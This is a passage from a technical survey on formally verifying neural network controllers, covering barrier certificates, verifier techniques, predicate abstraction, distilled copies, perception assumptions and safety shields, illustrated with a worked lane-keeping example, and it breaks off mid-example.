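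The third condition has several versions. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a stricter one, in which B may never increase from a state where B(s) ≤ 0, and then relaxes it with k-induction, which lets B rise a little for a few steps. A system described by differential equations has no next state, so the condition instead requires B to be falling wherever it is 0.

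*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses the preservation form and cites a standard result that a system is safe exactly when a certificate exists. A certificate implies safety by ordinary induction. Conversely, if the system is safe, B can be 0 on every reachable state and 1 everywhere else. This function satisfies all three conditions, but writing it down requires the exact reachable set, so the practical problem is to find a B simple enough to compute and check.

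### A controller with two ReLU units

Let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, in some unit, with a sign for left or right. Without steering, the distance grows by 20 per cent at every step. The controller pushes back by half the distance, up to a limit of 1:

```
x′ = 1.2x + u
u  = clip(−0.5x, −1, 1)
```

The clip function replaces anything below −1 with −1 and anything above 1 with 1. A very small neural network computes the same controller. It needs two ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

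```
u = ReLU(1 − 0.5x) − ReLU(−0.5x − 1) − 1
```

The vehicle starts with |x| at most 3 and is unsafe if |x| exceeds 8. The obvious candidate invariant is the requirement |x| ≤ 8, which corresponds to B(x) = |x| − 8. It satisfies the first two conditions but not the third. At x = 8 the controller pushes as hard as it can, and the next state is 9.6 − 1 = 8.6. The vehicle never reaches 8 from its starting positions, so this counterexample to induction doesn't show that the vehicle can become unsafe.

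One way to repair the candidate is to remove the states that fail. Every state above 7.5 leads beyond 8, so the bound drops to 7.5. But 7.5 leads to 8, which is now outside the bound, so the bound drops again, to 7.08, then 6.74, then 6.45. After 20 rounds it is 5.08. Each round removes a sixth of the remaining distance to 5, so the bound never reaches it. Every removal is correct, since the vehicle would eventually pass 8 from any state above 5. At 5, the growth takes the state to 6 and the push brings it back to 5.

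The bound |x| ≤ 4 is inductive because the state 4 leads to 3.8, −4 leads to −3.8, and every state between −4 and 4 stays in that range. So B(x) = |x| − 4 is a barrier certificate, as is |x| − c for any c from 3 to 5.

Working forwards is quicker here. From the starting states, |x| ≤ 3, one step leads to |x| ≤ 2.6, so the starting set is already inductive. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use this kind of test in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* to certify a controller for unlimited time. They compute the states reachable after each step and stop when a new set fits inside the previous one. In larger systems this may never happen, because the computed sets also contain unreachable states, which accumulate.

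### Training a certificate

Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates in 2004. Many early methods looked for a polynomial B by numerical optimisation, which generally requires the system's equations to be polynomial too. Researchers began training neural networks to serve as B in about 2020. Fossil, a tool released in 2021 with a second version in 2024, automated the process and is still a common baseline.

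Training alone proves nothing, because it only fits B to a sample of states. As *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes, a learned certificate carries no guarantee until someone verifies it. Fossil and many similar tools therefore use counterexample-guided synthesis, a loop between a learner and a verifier. In the version by Wooding and colleagues it works like this:

1. Sample states from the whole state space and compute the successor of each.
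2. Train B on the samples. The training loss measures how far B is from satisfying each condition. An initial state with B(s) = 0.3, for example, adds to the loss, while one with B(s) well below 0 adds nothing.
3. Give the verifier the negated conditions. It looks for an initial state where B is positive, an unsafe state where B is not, or a step that breaks the third condition.
4. If no such state exists anywhere, B is a certificate. If the verifier finds one, add it to the samples and return to step 2.

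In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) writes that the learner needs only samples of the system's behaviour, while the verifier uses full knowledge of the model. The loop between them can also train the controller and the certificate together. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) cites an earlier method that trained ReLU controllers together with certificates that a system settles at a target.

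In one of their examples, Wooding and colleagues trained a B with four hidden units for a system with two variables, using 1,000 sampled states. The solver found a counterexample because B was positive on part of the initial region. They added 20 points around the counterexample and retrained, and the new B passed. Another system took seven attempts.

Neural training lacks the guarantee of eventual success that ICE learners can have. The loss may not reach zero, and a change that fixes one state can break a condition elsewhere. The loop continues until the verifier accepts a candidate or someone stops it.

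### How a verifier covers infinitely many states

An SMT solver takes a formula that combines logic with arithmetic and looks for values that make it true. One such solver, dReal, can handle sines and exponentials, so it can work with the exact formula of a network that contains them. The computation required rises steeply with the size of the network.

Mixed-integer programming exploits the fact that a ReLU unit has only two modes. In the clipped controller, each unit either passes its input on or outputs 0, and once we fix the modes, the whole system is linear:

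| Position | ReLU units switched on | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| x below −2 | both | 1.2x + 1 |
| x from −2 to 2 | the first | 0.7x |
| x above 2 | neither | 1.2x − 1 |

In each row, the proof that |x| ≤ 4 is preserved is a short linear calculation, not much harder than the bridge proofs. A mixed-integer solver represents each unit's mode by a variable that is 0 or 1 and searches for a combination that permits a violation. A network with 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰. Solvers rule out most of them in large groups, but Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, report that mixed-integer encodings do not scale to large networks.

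Bound propagation calculates a range guaranteed to contain every possible output. The simplest kind uses intervals. If |x| ≤ 4, then 1.2x is between −4.8 and 4.8 and u is between −1 and 1, so x′ is between −5.8 and 5.8. This range is correct but too wide to prove that |x′| ≤ 4, because the calculation leaves out the fact that u is negative when x is large.

The verifier can then split the range and try again. For x from 2 to 4, u is exactly −1, so x′ is between 1.4 and 3.8. For x from 0 to 2, the interval for x′ is −1 to 2.4. The negative half is the mirror image, so four pieces are enough for the proof. Repeatedly bounding and splitting like this is called branch and bound.

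Linear bounds avoid the split in this example, because they keep the connection between u and x. Over the whole range |x| ≤ 4,

```
−0.375x − 0.5  ≤  u  ≤  −0.375x + 0.5
```

Adding 1.2x to each part shows that x′ lies between 0.825x − 0.5 and 0.825x + 0.5, so it is never more than 3.8 from zero. For a large network, the verifier bounds each unit by straight lines and combines the lines layer by layer. Graphics processors can do this for many regions at once. Akinwande and colleagues extend the method to the physical system, linking controller and dynamics over several time steps in one calculation. Their guarantee covers a fixed number of steps, whereas the guarantee from a barrier certificate has no time limit.

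### Proof, counterexample or no answer

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into triangular regions, or their higher-dimensional equivalents. For each region, the verifier first tries to prove the certificate's conditions using the linear bounds. If that fails, it uses the opposite bounds to look for a state that definitely violates them. If both attempts fail, it splits the region by bisecting its longest edge and repeats both tests on the two halves.

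A proof covers every state in the region, including those that nobody sampled. A counterexample shows that B is not a valid certificate, but the controller may still be safe, as it was when 8 led to 8.6. Proving the controller unsafe requires a complete run from a starting state to an unsafe one.

dReal works with a small numerical tolerance, so it may report a counterexample where a condition does hold, but only barely. In the clipped example, |x| ≤ 5 is a valid invariant, but x = 5 leads to exactly 5, so even a tiny tolerance could make the invariant look false. This is one reason to train with a margin.

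The verifier gives no answer when it runs out of time or its bounds are too loose. Kresse and colleagues stress that a controller they cannot certify may still be safe. Faster computers would not remove this outcome entirely, because no algorithm can always decide whether an unsafe state is reachable in sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches. When an Event-B prover stops without a result, it is likewise unclear whether the proof obligation holds.

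Simulation can provide a weaker guarantee than a proof. Some methods in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* treat the trained certificate and controller as a black box and use sampled runs to show that the system stays safe with high probability for a limited time.

### How large a system can be

Results from 2025 and 2026 range from systems with two variables to one with 13,659. Most do not involve checking a trained controller, and the largest depend on a special property of the dynamics.

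| Work | State variables | Certificate network | Time | Successes | Trained controller in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertovec and colleagues | include a cart-pole with 4 | two or three hidden layers, up to 256 units wide | 1.7 s to 36 min | 6 of 6 networks | no |
| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | 2 to 9 | about ten units | 0.5 to 19 s on average | 130 of 130 runs | no |
| Wooding and colleagues | 2 in the main example | four hidden units | second attempt | 3 of 3 systems | no |
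| Alavi and colleagues | 2 to 13,659 | special monotone design | 5 s to 3.9 h | all reported systems | in some cases |

Vertovec and colleagues ran their own verifier and dReal on the same trained networks. On two benchmarks their verifier took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820. On two others dReal ran out of time. Their verifier took 145 seconds on the largest network, but 36 minutes and more than three million regions on a much smaller one, so verification time depends on more than network size. They used a desktop computer with a modest graphics card.

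Their certificates are control barrier functions, for which the third condition requires only that *some* permitted action keeps the system inside the invariant. The verifier does not check whether a particular neural controller would choose such an action. The cart-pole requirement restricts the cart's position but does not require the pole to stay balanced.

Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, combine training and verification. They pass whole sets of states through the network and calculate the loss from the worst value each set could produce. A loss of zero is therefore a proof, so no separate check is needed. They tested 13 systems from ten random starting points each, and every run succeeded. Fossil succeeded in 70 per cent of runs on a linear system with six variables and 80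 per cent on one with eight.

Fossil was still faster on four of the 13 systems, and on one of them it took 0.1 seconds compared with 19. The perfect success rate also depended on choosing a suitable network and settings. In further tests on the system that had taken 19 seconds, the simplest network never produced a certificate.

The k-inductive certificate that Wooding and colleagues found for their main example fails the ordinary conditions. They conclude that only the relaxed conditions gave them a solution. That is a fair account of their search, but another function could still satisfy the ordinary conditions, and one must exist if the system is safe. K-induction helps because a simpler function may satisfy the relaxed conditions.

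The system with 13,659 variables is a network of coupled oscillators based on a model of a power grid. Alavi and colleagues certified it, together with a trained controller, in 787 seconds. Their method applies to monotone systems, in which raising any variable never lowers any part of the next state. The clipped controller's system is monotone because 1.2x + u increases with x. To prove that |x| ≤ 4 is preserved, it is therefore enough to calculate that 4 leads to 3.8 and −4 leads to −3.8, since every state between −4 and 4 must then lead to a state between −3.8 and 3.8.

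With more variables, the method divides the state space into boxes and checks only their corners. If the lowest corner of a box is inside the invariant, the successor of the highest corner must be inside too. This replaces a search through each box with a few simulator runs. The oscillator network needed only 13,666 simulator queries.

Another requirement is that if a state is unsafe, every state with larger values must be unsafe too. A limit on traffic density meets this requirement directly, but a lane with an edge on each side does not. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, though their benchmarks are all already monotone. Even for monotone systems, verification can take a lot of computation. A traffic model with 1,000 variables required k-induction over 50,000 steps, and one with two variables needed 103,000 boxes with ordinary induction.

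The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. In tests by Alavi and colleagues, Fossil 2.0 did not finish within 12 hours on a population model with three variables, yet in tests by Kranzlmüller and colleagues, Fossil solved a different system with nine variables in 1.6 seconds. For systems with random disturbances, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) improves on the previous best method but reports a limit of five variables. Outside special classes such as monotone systems, the successful examples here have fewer than ten variables.

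### What the proof assumes about the world

A proof applies only to the equations that the verifier received. If the vehicle's distance from the lane centre actually grows by 40 per cent per step instead of 20, the same controller fails. From 3 the vehicle moves to 3.2, then 3.48, and passes 8 at the eighth step, although the network is unchanged and its output still never exceeds 1 in either direction. Checking a network in isolation therefore cannot establish the safety of the closed loop, a limitation that *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automated drug delivery, identifies in most network verifiers.

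A certificate can leave room for small errors. With the bound 4, the worst next state is 3.8, so the proof still holds if an unmodelled disturbance adds at most 0.2 at each step. The bound 3 allows a disturbance of up to 0.4, and the bound 5 allows none. All three bounds are correct for the exact equations, but they are not equally useful on a real road.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, calculate the margin that a learned model of the dynamics requires. They compare the model with the true system on a grid of states and allow for larger errors between the grid points:

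```
ε = largest error on the grid + ½ (L_true + L_model) · |Δ|
```

Here |Δ| measures the spacing of the grid, and the two values of L limit how quickly the true and learned dynamics can change from one state to another. The certificate must then hold with a margin proportional to ε. They certify string stability, meaning that a disturbance does not grow as it passes along a line of vehicles, but the same reasoning works for a barrier certificate. The weak point is L_true, which they assume is known from physics. If the assumed value is too low, the margin is too small and the proof does not cover the real system.

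The dynamics that Wooding and colleagues call unknown are only partly so. An engineer supplies a list of mathematical terms that must include every term in the real equations, and the method calculates their coefficients from one recorded run. With six terms, a run of seven steps was enough. The recording must be free of noise, although Wooding and colleagues expect that other researchers' results on noisy data would extend the method to noisy recordings.

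These methods also generally assume that the controller receives the true state. In the clipped example, the bound 4 still holds with any measurement error up to 2, because at x = 4 the controller reads at least 2 and pushes with full force. But if the sensor sticks at 0, the controller does nothing, and a vehicle that starts at 3 passes 8 at the sixth step. To cover sensor faults, the engineer has to include them in the function f, so that the verifier checks every reading the sensor might give.

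### What the search learns from a failure

For the first candidate in the clipped example, the failed obligation is

```
|x| ≤ 8  ⊢  |1.2x + ReLU(1 − 0.5x) − ReLU(−0.5x − 1) − 1| ≤ 8
```

HREMO's configuration heuristics would extract one variable, some arithmetic and a comparison. The important number, 5, does not appear. It solves 1.2x − 1 = x, and is the value at which the controller can only just keep x from growing.

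A realistic network provides even less information that such heuristics can use. A certificate with two inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has 4,417 weights and biases, none of which represents a concept an engineer would name. Both inputs occur in every preservation obligation, so the heuristic that singled out two variables in Mondex would select every variable here.

The failure does provide numbers, including the counterexample and the size of the violation, but HREMO did not use them. In the clipped example, the bound 8 overshoots by 0.6 and the bound 7.5 by 0.5. A straight line through these points reaches zero at 5. A search that uses the size of the overshoot can go straight to 5 after two failures, and one that also requires a margin of 0.2 arrives at 4. The trimming procedure never reached either bound because it used each failure only to discard states.

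During neural training, the loss measures how badly B fails, and its gradient shows how to change each weight to reduce the failure. Unlike HREMO's yes-or-no proof test, the loss can measure partial progress. But training only adjusts the weights of a network whose size and structure are fixed in advance. If no setting of those weights gives a valid certificate, further training cannot help.

An inconclusive region is less informative because it may contain no violation. A learner that treated every such region as a counterexample could discard a valid certificate. The region does show where the verifier needs to calculate more precisely. Vertovec and colleagues found that most splitting happened where B or the expression in the third condition was close to zero.

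Kresse and colleagues use failures to repair the controller instead of the certificate. Their system, ReachECO, works with controllers that divide the state space into cells and choose one action for each cell. It computes boxes of reachable states step by step. When a box could lead to an unsafe state, it becomes a "repair obligation", and ReachECO searches for a different action that is safe from every state in the box. If it finds none, it goes back one step and searches for a sequence of safe actions one step longer. For example, if a car is too close to an obstacle to stop, the repair makes it brake at an earlier step.

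This resembles how IC3 works backward from a bad state, but it produces a changed controller. ReachECO leaves the actions in all other cells unchanged, which limits the risk of breaking behaviour that already worked. It produced certified controllers on three benchmarks, including one for a car and one for docking. In the clipped example, it could not repair the controller for a vehicle that started beyond 5, because no action within the limit of 1 would bring the vehicle back. If ReachECO reaches the starting states without finding a safe alternative, it returns "unknown", because a safe action may exist that its bounds were too loose to confirm.

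## Where do the concepts come from when the controller has no readable variables?

HR starts from variables that an engineer has named, such as idleFP and statusF in the Mondex model. A neural network has weights, which stay fixed after training, and activations, the numbers its units output for a particular input. Nobody chose the weights or activations to stand for anything. When a check fails, the verifier returns a state in which the controller breaks the property, as *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes. If that state is a robot on square 9 with its battery at 80 per cent, the state alone doesn't show whether the failure depends on the position, the battery level, or both.

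Researchers have looked for concepts in the variables of the physical system, in the network's activations, in simpler copies of the network, and in the readings that a camera passes to the controller. Not all of these lead to a proof about the network itself.

### Predicates about the physical state

Even if the controller is unreadable, the system it controls usually has named variables, such as a position or the number of blocks on a table. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) uses these variables to verify policies, which are controllers that choose one action from a list. Its method, policy predicate abstraction, takes a set of statements called predicates, such as x ≥ 10, and groups together the states that agree on all of them.

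The method then draws an arrow from one group to another if the network's action in at least one state of the first leads to a state in the second. If no chain of arrows leads from a group with a start state to a group with an unsafe state, the policy is safe. The groups reachable from the start states then form an inductive invariant, because no step leads out of them.

Marabou, an SMT solver designed for neural networks, checks whether each arrow exists. Each query covers a single decision, so it contains one copy of the network, whereas a formula for a 20-step run would contain 20 copies.

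In the 2022 version, people wrote the predicates by hand, which *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) criticised as a lot of extra work. The choice of predicates also had a large effect on the running time. With too few predicates, the groups are large and each query is slow, but the number of groups can grow exponentially as predicates are added, up to 2ᵏ for k predicates.

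*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) takes its predicates from failed proofs. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of numbered squares with a drop at square 10. It starts on any square up to 7, and at each step it either waits or advances three squares. The network advances from squares 0 to 4 and from square 9, and waits everywhere else. Advancing from 9 is a mistake, but it is harmless because the robot never reaches that square.

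1. The requirement supplies the first predicate, x ≥ 10, which gives two groups: squares up to 9, and the drop.
2. The network advances from 9 to 12, so an arrow leads from the first group to the drop.
3. The method looks for a real run with the same action. The robot could start on 7 and advance to 10, but the network waits on 7. The arrow exists only because 7 and 9 are in the same group.
4. The predicate x < 9 separates them. The groups are now the squares up to 8, square 9, and the drop. The network waits on 6, 7 and 8, so no arrow leaves the first group, and the policy is safe.

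The resulting invariant is x ≤ 8. The new predicate came from comparing two states in which the network acts differently.

Sometimes the physical system alone makes the run impossible. If the robot starts at x ≤ 6, a single advance cannot reach the drop, whatever the network does. The method then works backwards from the requirement. One advance reaches the drop if x + 3 ≥ 10, so the method adds the predicate x ≥ 7. This kind of refinement was the more common on most of the test problems.

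Vinzent and colleagues also tried predicates that isolate only the state in which the network disagreed, much like excluding counterexamples one at a time. That version was faster on 11 problems, mostly easy ones, but solved three fewer problems.

The experiments covered 27 networks, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units, on stacking blocks, sliding tiles and driving a truck over a weak bridge. Within 12 hours per network, the method proved 14 safe, found unsafe runs for six, and gave no answer for seven. The fastest proof took 8.6 seconds and used 19 predicates, and the longest took almost the full 12 hours and used 128. A standard model checker, nuXmv, found some of the unsafe runs faster but could not prove any network safe.

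Two of the 14 safe networks were for the sliding-tile puzzle. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) reports that the networks for that puzzle never reach the goal. A controller that never reaches its goal can easily be safe, just as an Event-B event whose guard is never true preserves every invariant.

Each predicate that this method takes from the network's decisions compares one variable with one number. That was enough in the corridor. But if a network advanced whenever x + y < 10, separate comparisons on x and y could only approximate the slanting boundary with a staircase. Describing the boundary exactly remains an open problem.

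### Which variables matter?

When two states differ in several variables, the 2023 method adds a predicate for each of those variables. Suppose the robot's network also takes the battery level as input, and the two states are square 7 at 30 per cent and square 9 at 80 per cent. The method would add one predicate about the square and another about the battery, even if the battery level doesn't affect the network's output.

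*Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a solver to find which variables affect the network's decision. The solver starts from square 9 with the battery at 80 per cent, where the network advances, and lets the battery level vary towards 30. If it can prove that the network advances at every level in between, the battery is irrelevant and only the square gets a predicate. HREMO could pick out the relevant variables from the failed formula, but here the formula contains every variable, so the solver has to test the influence of each.

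The test applies only near the chosen state, so the battery might matter on square 3. Its result can also depend on the order in which the solver considers the variables. Selecting variables this way sometimes made verification faster, but no version was consistently best.

### Real-valued variables and chance

Jain and colleagues also applied policy predicate abstraction to Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot that measures its distance to obstacles with a laser sensor. Its variables are real numbers, so it has infinitely many states. They checked whether the robot would ever drive into a wall a given number of steps away. For a network that avoided the wall, the verification time stayed constant as they increased the distance, because the method found the same small reason for safety every time.

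Failures are harder to use when outcomes are probabilistic. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) calculates bounds on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. A counterexample is then a set of runs from one start state whose probabilities add up to more than the permitted limit. In some tests the method had to collect more than 10,000 runs.

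For one policy that stacks four blocks, the method took 18 seconds to show that the worst-case probability of an unsafe state is between 0.37 and 0.41. It completed the analysis on 16 of 32 problems. On ten of the others, it showed only that the probability was at least 0.1.

All these proofs are about the network itself, combined with a formal model of its surroundings, so the method needs that model and full access to the network's weights. It also assumes that the network reads the model's variables directly, which is not true of a network that reads camera images.

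### Patterns of active units

Every input switches some of a network's ReLU units on and others off, producing a pattern in each layer. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) use these patterns as concepts. They run the network on many inputs, recording the pattern in one layer and whether the output has a property of interest, such as "steer left".

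A decision-tree learner then looks for short rules, such as "the network steers left whenever unit 3 is on and unit 7 is off." Gopinath and colleagues discard any rule that a recorded input contradicts, and a solver checks whether the others hold for every possible input. If a proof fails, they can strengthen the rule by fixing the state of more units and, as a last resort, of every unit in the layer.

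The procedure resembles HREMO's, and a proved rule is true of the network itself. However, the rule describes only a single decision, and an invariant has to cover what happens after many decisions.

The two-unit lane controller from the previous section illustrates the difference. When both units are off, the controller pushes left with full force, and this rule is easy to prove. But the patterns divide the road into just three zones, with boundaries at −2 and 2, where the controller reaches full force. The vehicle can start in any zone, so an invariant made only from these patterns would have to include every position on the road, even the unsafe ones. A useful invariant needs a bound from 3 to 5, which also depends on how fast the vehicle drifts, and the network contains no information about drift.

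Activation patterns can still help organise a proof, as they do in mixed-integer programming. They are also available for networks whose inputs are hard to describe. *Prophecy* (2025) presents a tool that infers properties from activations and reports initial work on models that process both images and text.

Activations can also supply numerical ranges. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) describes how to verify only the later layers of a network, starting from the values that an earlier layer can produce. A guaranteed range for those values may be too wide for the proof, so the alternative is to use the range observed on the training data. If a unit's value was always between 0.2 and 3.1 on that data, the proof assumes that it stays there, and a monitor checks this assumption while the system runs.

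Like HR's conjectures, the range comes from recorded examples. But no prover checks that values will stay within it for new inputs, so the safety proof applies only while the monitor finds every value within range.

### A simpler copy of the controller

Another option is to train a readable program or a set of decision trees to imitate the network, a process called distillation. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) constructs a short deterministic program using the network as a guide, then searches for an inductive invariant of the system under the program's control. The program's formula is explicit, so a prover can work with it as it would with an Event-B action.

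The paper warns that a safety proof for the program does not automatically apply to the network, which may behave in ways the program does not reproduce. The paper therefore uses the invariant to decide when the program should override the network.

In the lane example, suppose someone distils the controller using only recordings from within 2 of the centre. In that range the network's action is exactly −0.5x, so the copy is u = −0.5x. The copy matches the network on every recorded state, but the size of its action has no limit.

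| Position | Network's action | Next state with network | Copy's action | Next state with copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 1.4 | −1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | −1 | 3.8 | −2 | 2.8 |
| 6 | −1 | 6.2 | −3 | 4.2 |
| 8 | −1 | 8.6 | −4 | 5.6 |

The next state is always 0.7x when the copy is in control, so |x| ≤ 8 is an inductive invariant and the proof takes one line. But |x| ≤ 8 is not inductive when the network is in control, and a vehicle that starts at 6 then passes 8 at the seventh step.

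A proof about the copy can carry over to the network if someone bounds the difference between the two controllers' actions. For |x| ≤ 4, the copy's next state is at most 2.8 from the centre, and the two actions differ by at most 1. The network's next state is therefore at most 3.8 from the centre, so the bound 4 is an invariant for the network too. For |x| ≤ 8, the argument fails because the actions can differ by 3, which is more than the copy's margin of 2.4. The difference has to be bounded at every state in the invariant, not just at sampled states, which means verifying the network after all.

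Jain and colleagues distilled networks into tree ensembles. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as x < 3, and ends with a score for each action. The ensemble adds the trees' scores and takes the action with the highest total. For problems with integer variables, they recorded runs of each network from 5,000 random starting states and trained the trees to reproduce the network's scores.

Most of the copies chose the same action as the network in almost every test state. They were also easier to verify, often by a factor of ten or more. In several cases the proof for the copy took seconds, while the proof for the network did not finish in 12 hours.

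The Turtlebot experiment shows that a copy can match a network closely and still differ from it in safety. One of the original networks drives the robot into the wall. Its tree copies, which Jain and colleagues had chosen for how closely they matched the network, turn away at the last step and are safe. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training rewarded the copies for behaving differently. If a copy can avoid the network's unsafe action by accident, a proof that the copy is safe is weak evidence that the network is safe.

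One way to avoid this problem is to use the copy as the controller, so that the proof covers the system people run. The copy must then perform well enough, but good copies were sometimes hard to train in Beluga, a logistics problem based on work at Airbus.

Copies that are easy to verify may still be hard to read. Some of the ensembles had 30 trees with up to 15 questions on each path, so a single ensemble could have almost a million endpoints. Each question is a simple comparison, but a person could not work out the controller's overall rule by reading them.

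Verifying such copies may not require concepts. *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) presents a method that stores sets of states in compact graphs called binary decision diagrams. It follows the policy from the starting states until it reaches an unsafe state or finds no new states. The incremental version gave an answer for 27 of 30 tree-ensemble policies, and predicate abstraction gave one for 26. On a policy that stacks six blocks, the incremental version took 12 seconds and predicate abstraction took 2,118. The method requires variables with finitely many values, and the graph it produces lists the reachable states without giving a short reason for safety.

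### Assumptions about what the camera reports

A controller may receive its information from a second network that turns images into estimates, such as the distance from the lane centre. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) separates this perception network from the rest of the system. It first checks that the controller and the vehicle are safe with perfect perception, which exposes any errors unrelated to the camera. It then calculates the weakest assumption about perception that still guarantees safety, which is the one that allows the most wrong estimates.

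The lane example is small enough to calculate this by hand. The controller now steers by a reading r instead of the true distance x. Beyond 5, even full force cannot bring the vehicle back, so each reading has to keep the next state within 5:

```
1.2x + clip(−0.5r, −1, 1)  ≤  5
```

For a vehicle to the right of the centre, this gives the following conditions, and the left side is the mirror image.

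| True distance x | Acceptable readings |
|---|---|
| up to 3.33 | any |
| 4 | −0.4 or more |
| 4.5 | 0.8 or more |
| 5 | 2 or more |

Near the centre, any camera reading is acceptable. At 4, the reading can even place the vehicle slightly on the wrong side. The reading has to be roughly right only close to 5. This condition uses two quantities that an engineer can understand, the true distance and the reported one, and the calculation doesn't use anything inside the perception network.

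The proof covers the controller and the vehicle. To cover the whole system, someone would also have to prove that the perception network always satisfies the assumption. The 2023 paper instead uses the assumption to train, test and monitor the network. A tester could take images recorded at a known distance of 5 and check that the network reports at least 2 for each.

Monitoring is harder because a monitor in the vehicle receives the readings but not the true distance. The method can produce an assumption about the readings alone, but that assumption may be too strict. In the lane example, if the first two readings are 0, the controller does nothing and the vehicle could be anywhere up to 4.32 to the right or left. A third reading that is safe on one side would be unsafe on the other, so the monitor would have to raise an alarm even if the vehicle was exactly in the centre and the camera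 was working perfectly.

Some networks go straight from an image to an action, with no estimate in between. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) handles these by placing an image generator in front of the controller. The generator turns a few numbers, such as the vehicle's position, into an image, and the controller turns the image into an action. Together they form one network with a small number of readable inputs, which ordinary closed-loop verifiers can analyse. The proof applies to the original controller, but only for images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover fog if the generator never produces foggy images.

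### Direct trials of theory formation

A brief literature search found no trial of HR, or a similar theory-formation program, on a learned controller. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* notes that theory formation gets less research attention today but can also apply outside mathematics. Its example is BACON, a 1983 program designed to rediscover empirical laws in chemistry.

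In the corridor example, HR could form a suitable invariant. Recorded runs would give it the robot's square at each step and the highest starting square, 7. By comparing these two columns, it could conjecture that the robot never goes beyond its highest starting square, or x ≤ 7. Advancing would take the robot past square 7 only from squares 5, 6 and 7, and a solver could prove that the network waits on all three. The conjecture is therefore inductive, and it implies that the robot never reaches the drop.

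HR could do this because the corridor model has a named position and already included the number HR needed as a constant. If the robot's network read camera images and the recordings contained only those images, HR would have to start from columns of pixel values, and its production rules would have to build the concept of position before they could build the invariant.

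## Can the proof cover a shield around the network instead?

Engineers can leave the network out of the safety proof by putting a shield between it and the vehicle. The shield is a checked component that blocks or replaces any action that would break a proved invariant. The proof has to hold whatever action the network outputs, so the network may use camera images or any other input. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) reviews the method for controllers that learn by trial and error, which otherwise have to try unsafe actions to learn.

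### Any permitted action will do

Let J be the invariant, and let P(s, u) mean that the shield permits action u in state s. J has to hold at the start and exclude every unsafe state, as before. It also has to meet two conditions:

```
preservation:   J(s) ∧ P(s, u)  ⇒  J(f(s, u))
availability:   J(s)  ⇒  P(s, u) for at least one possible action u
```

The network might pick any permitted action, so every permitted action must lead from J back into J. Every state in J must also have at least one permitted action, or the shield will have nothing to let through. If both conditions hold, a system that starts in J stays there forever, by induction.

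In the lane-keeping example, x′ = 1.2x + u, with u between −1 and 1. If J is |x| ≤ 4 and the shield permits exactly the actions whose next state is in J, then every permitted action preserves J by definition. The permitted actions to the right of the centre are as follows.

| Position x | Permitted actions u |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5 | −1 to 1 |
| 3 | −1 to 0.4 |
| 3.5 | −1 to −0.2 |
| 4 | −1 to −0.8 |

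Availability holds too, since the full push of −1 is permitted at every one of these positions. The left side is the mirror image.

The two-unit network already applies full force at 4, so this shield would never change its actions. But the same proof covers any replacement network, including a badly trained one that outputs +0.5 at 4. If the shield substitutes the nearest permitted action, −0.8, the next state is exactly 4. If the network keeps outputting +0.5 there, the vehicle will stay 4 from the centre indefinitely, which meets the safety specification but is useless for lane keeping.

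A shield must do more than check whether the next state is unsafe. Suppose it permits any action that keeps the vehicle within the safety limit of 8. From 7, even a full push towards the centre leads to 7.4 and then 7.88, where no permitted action is left, so availability fails. It fails in the same way for any bound above 5.

If the next state depends partly on chance, there may be no completely safe action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore relaxes the rule. Its shield blocks an action only if the probability of a violation after that action exceeds the lowest achievable probability by more than a chosen threshold.

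### An Event-B model that leaves the network out

The lane shield is easy to write as an Event-B event with u as a parameter:

```
event steer
  any    u
  where  −1 ≤ u ≤ 1
         −4 ≤ 1.2x + u ≤ 4
  then   x := 1.2x + u
```

The guard is the shield. Preservation is the usual invariant obligation, and availability is the deadlock obligation from the first bridge model, where n < d or 0 < n had to be true. The network only supplies a value for u. (Event-B's built-in numbers are integers, so a working model would need scaled units or an added theory of real numbers.)

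This is where Llano Rodriguez's kind of search applies most directly to a learned controller. The model has named variables, events and proof obligations, and ProB can produce traces by choosing permitted actions at random. If the engineer starts with the requirement |x| ≤ 8 as the invariant and a guard that keeps the next state within 8, the failed obligation is short:

```
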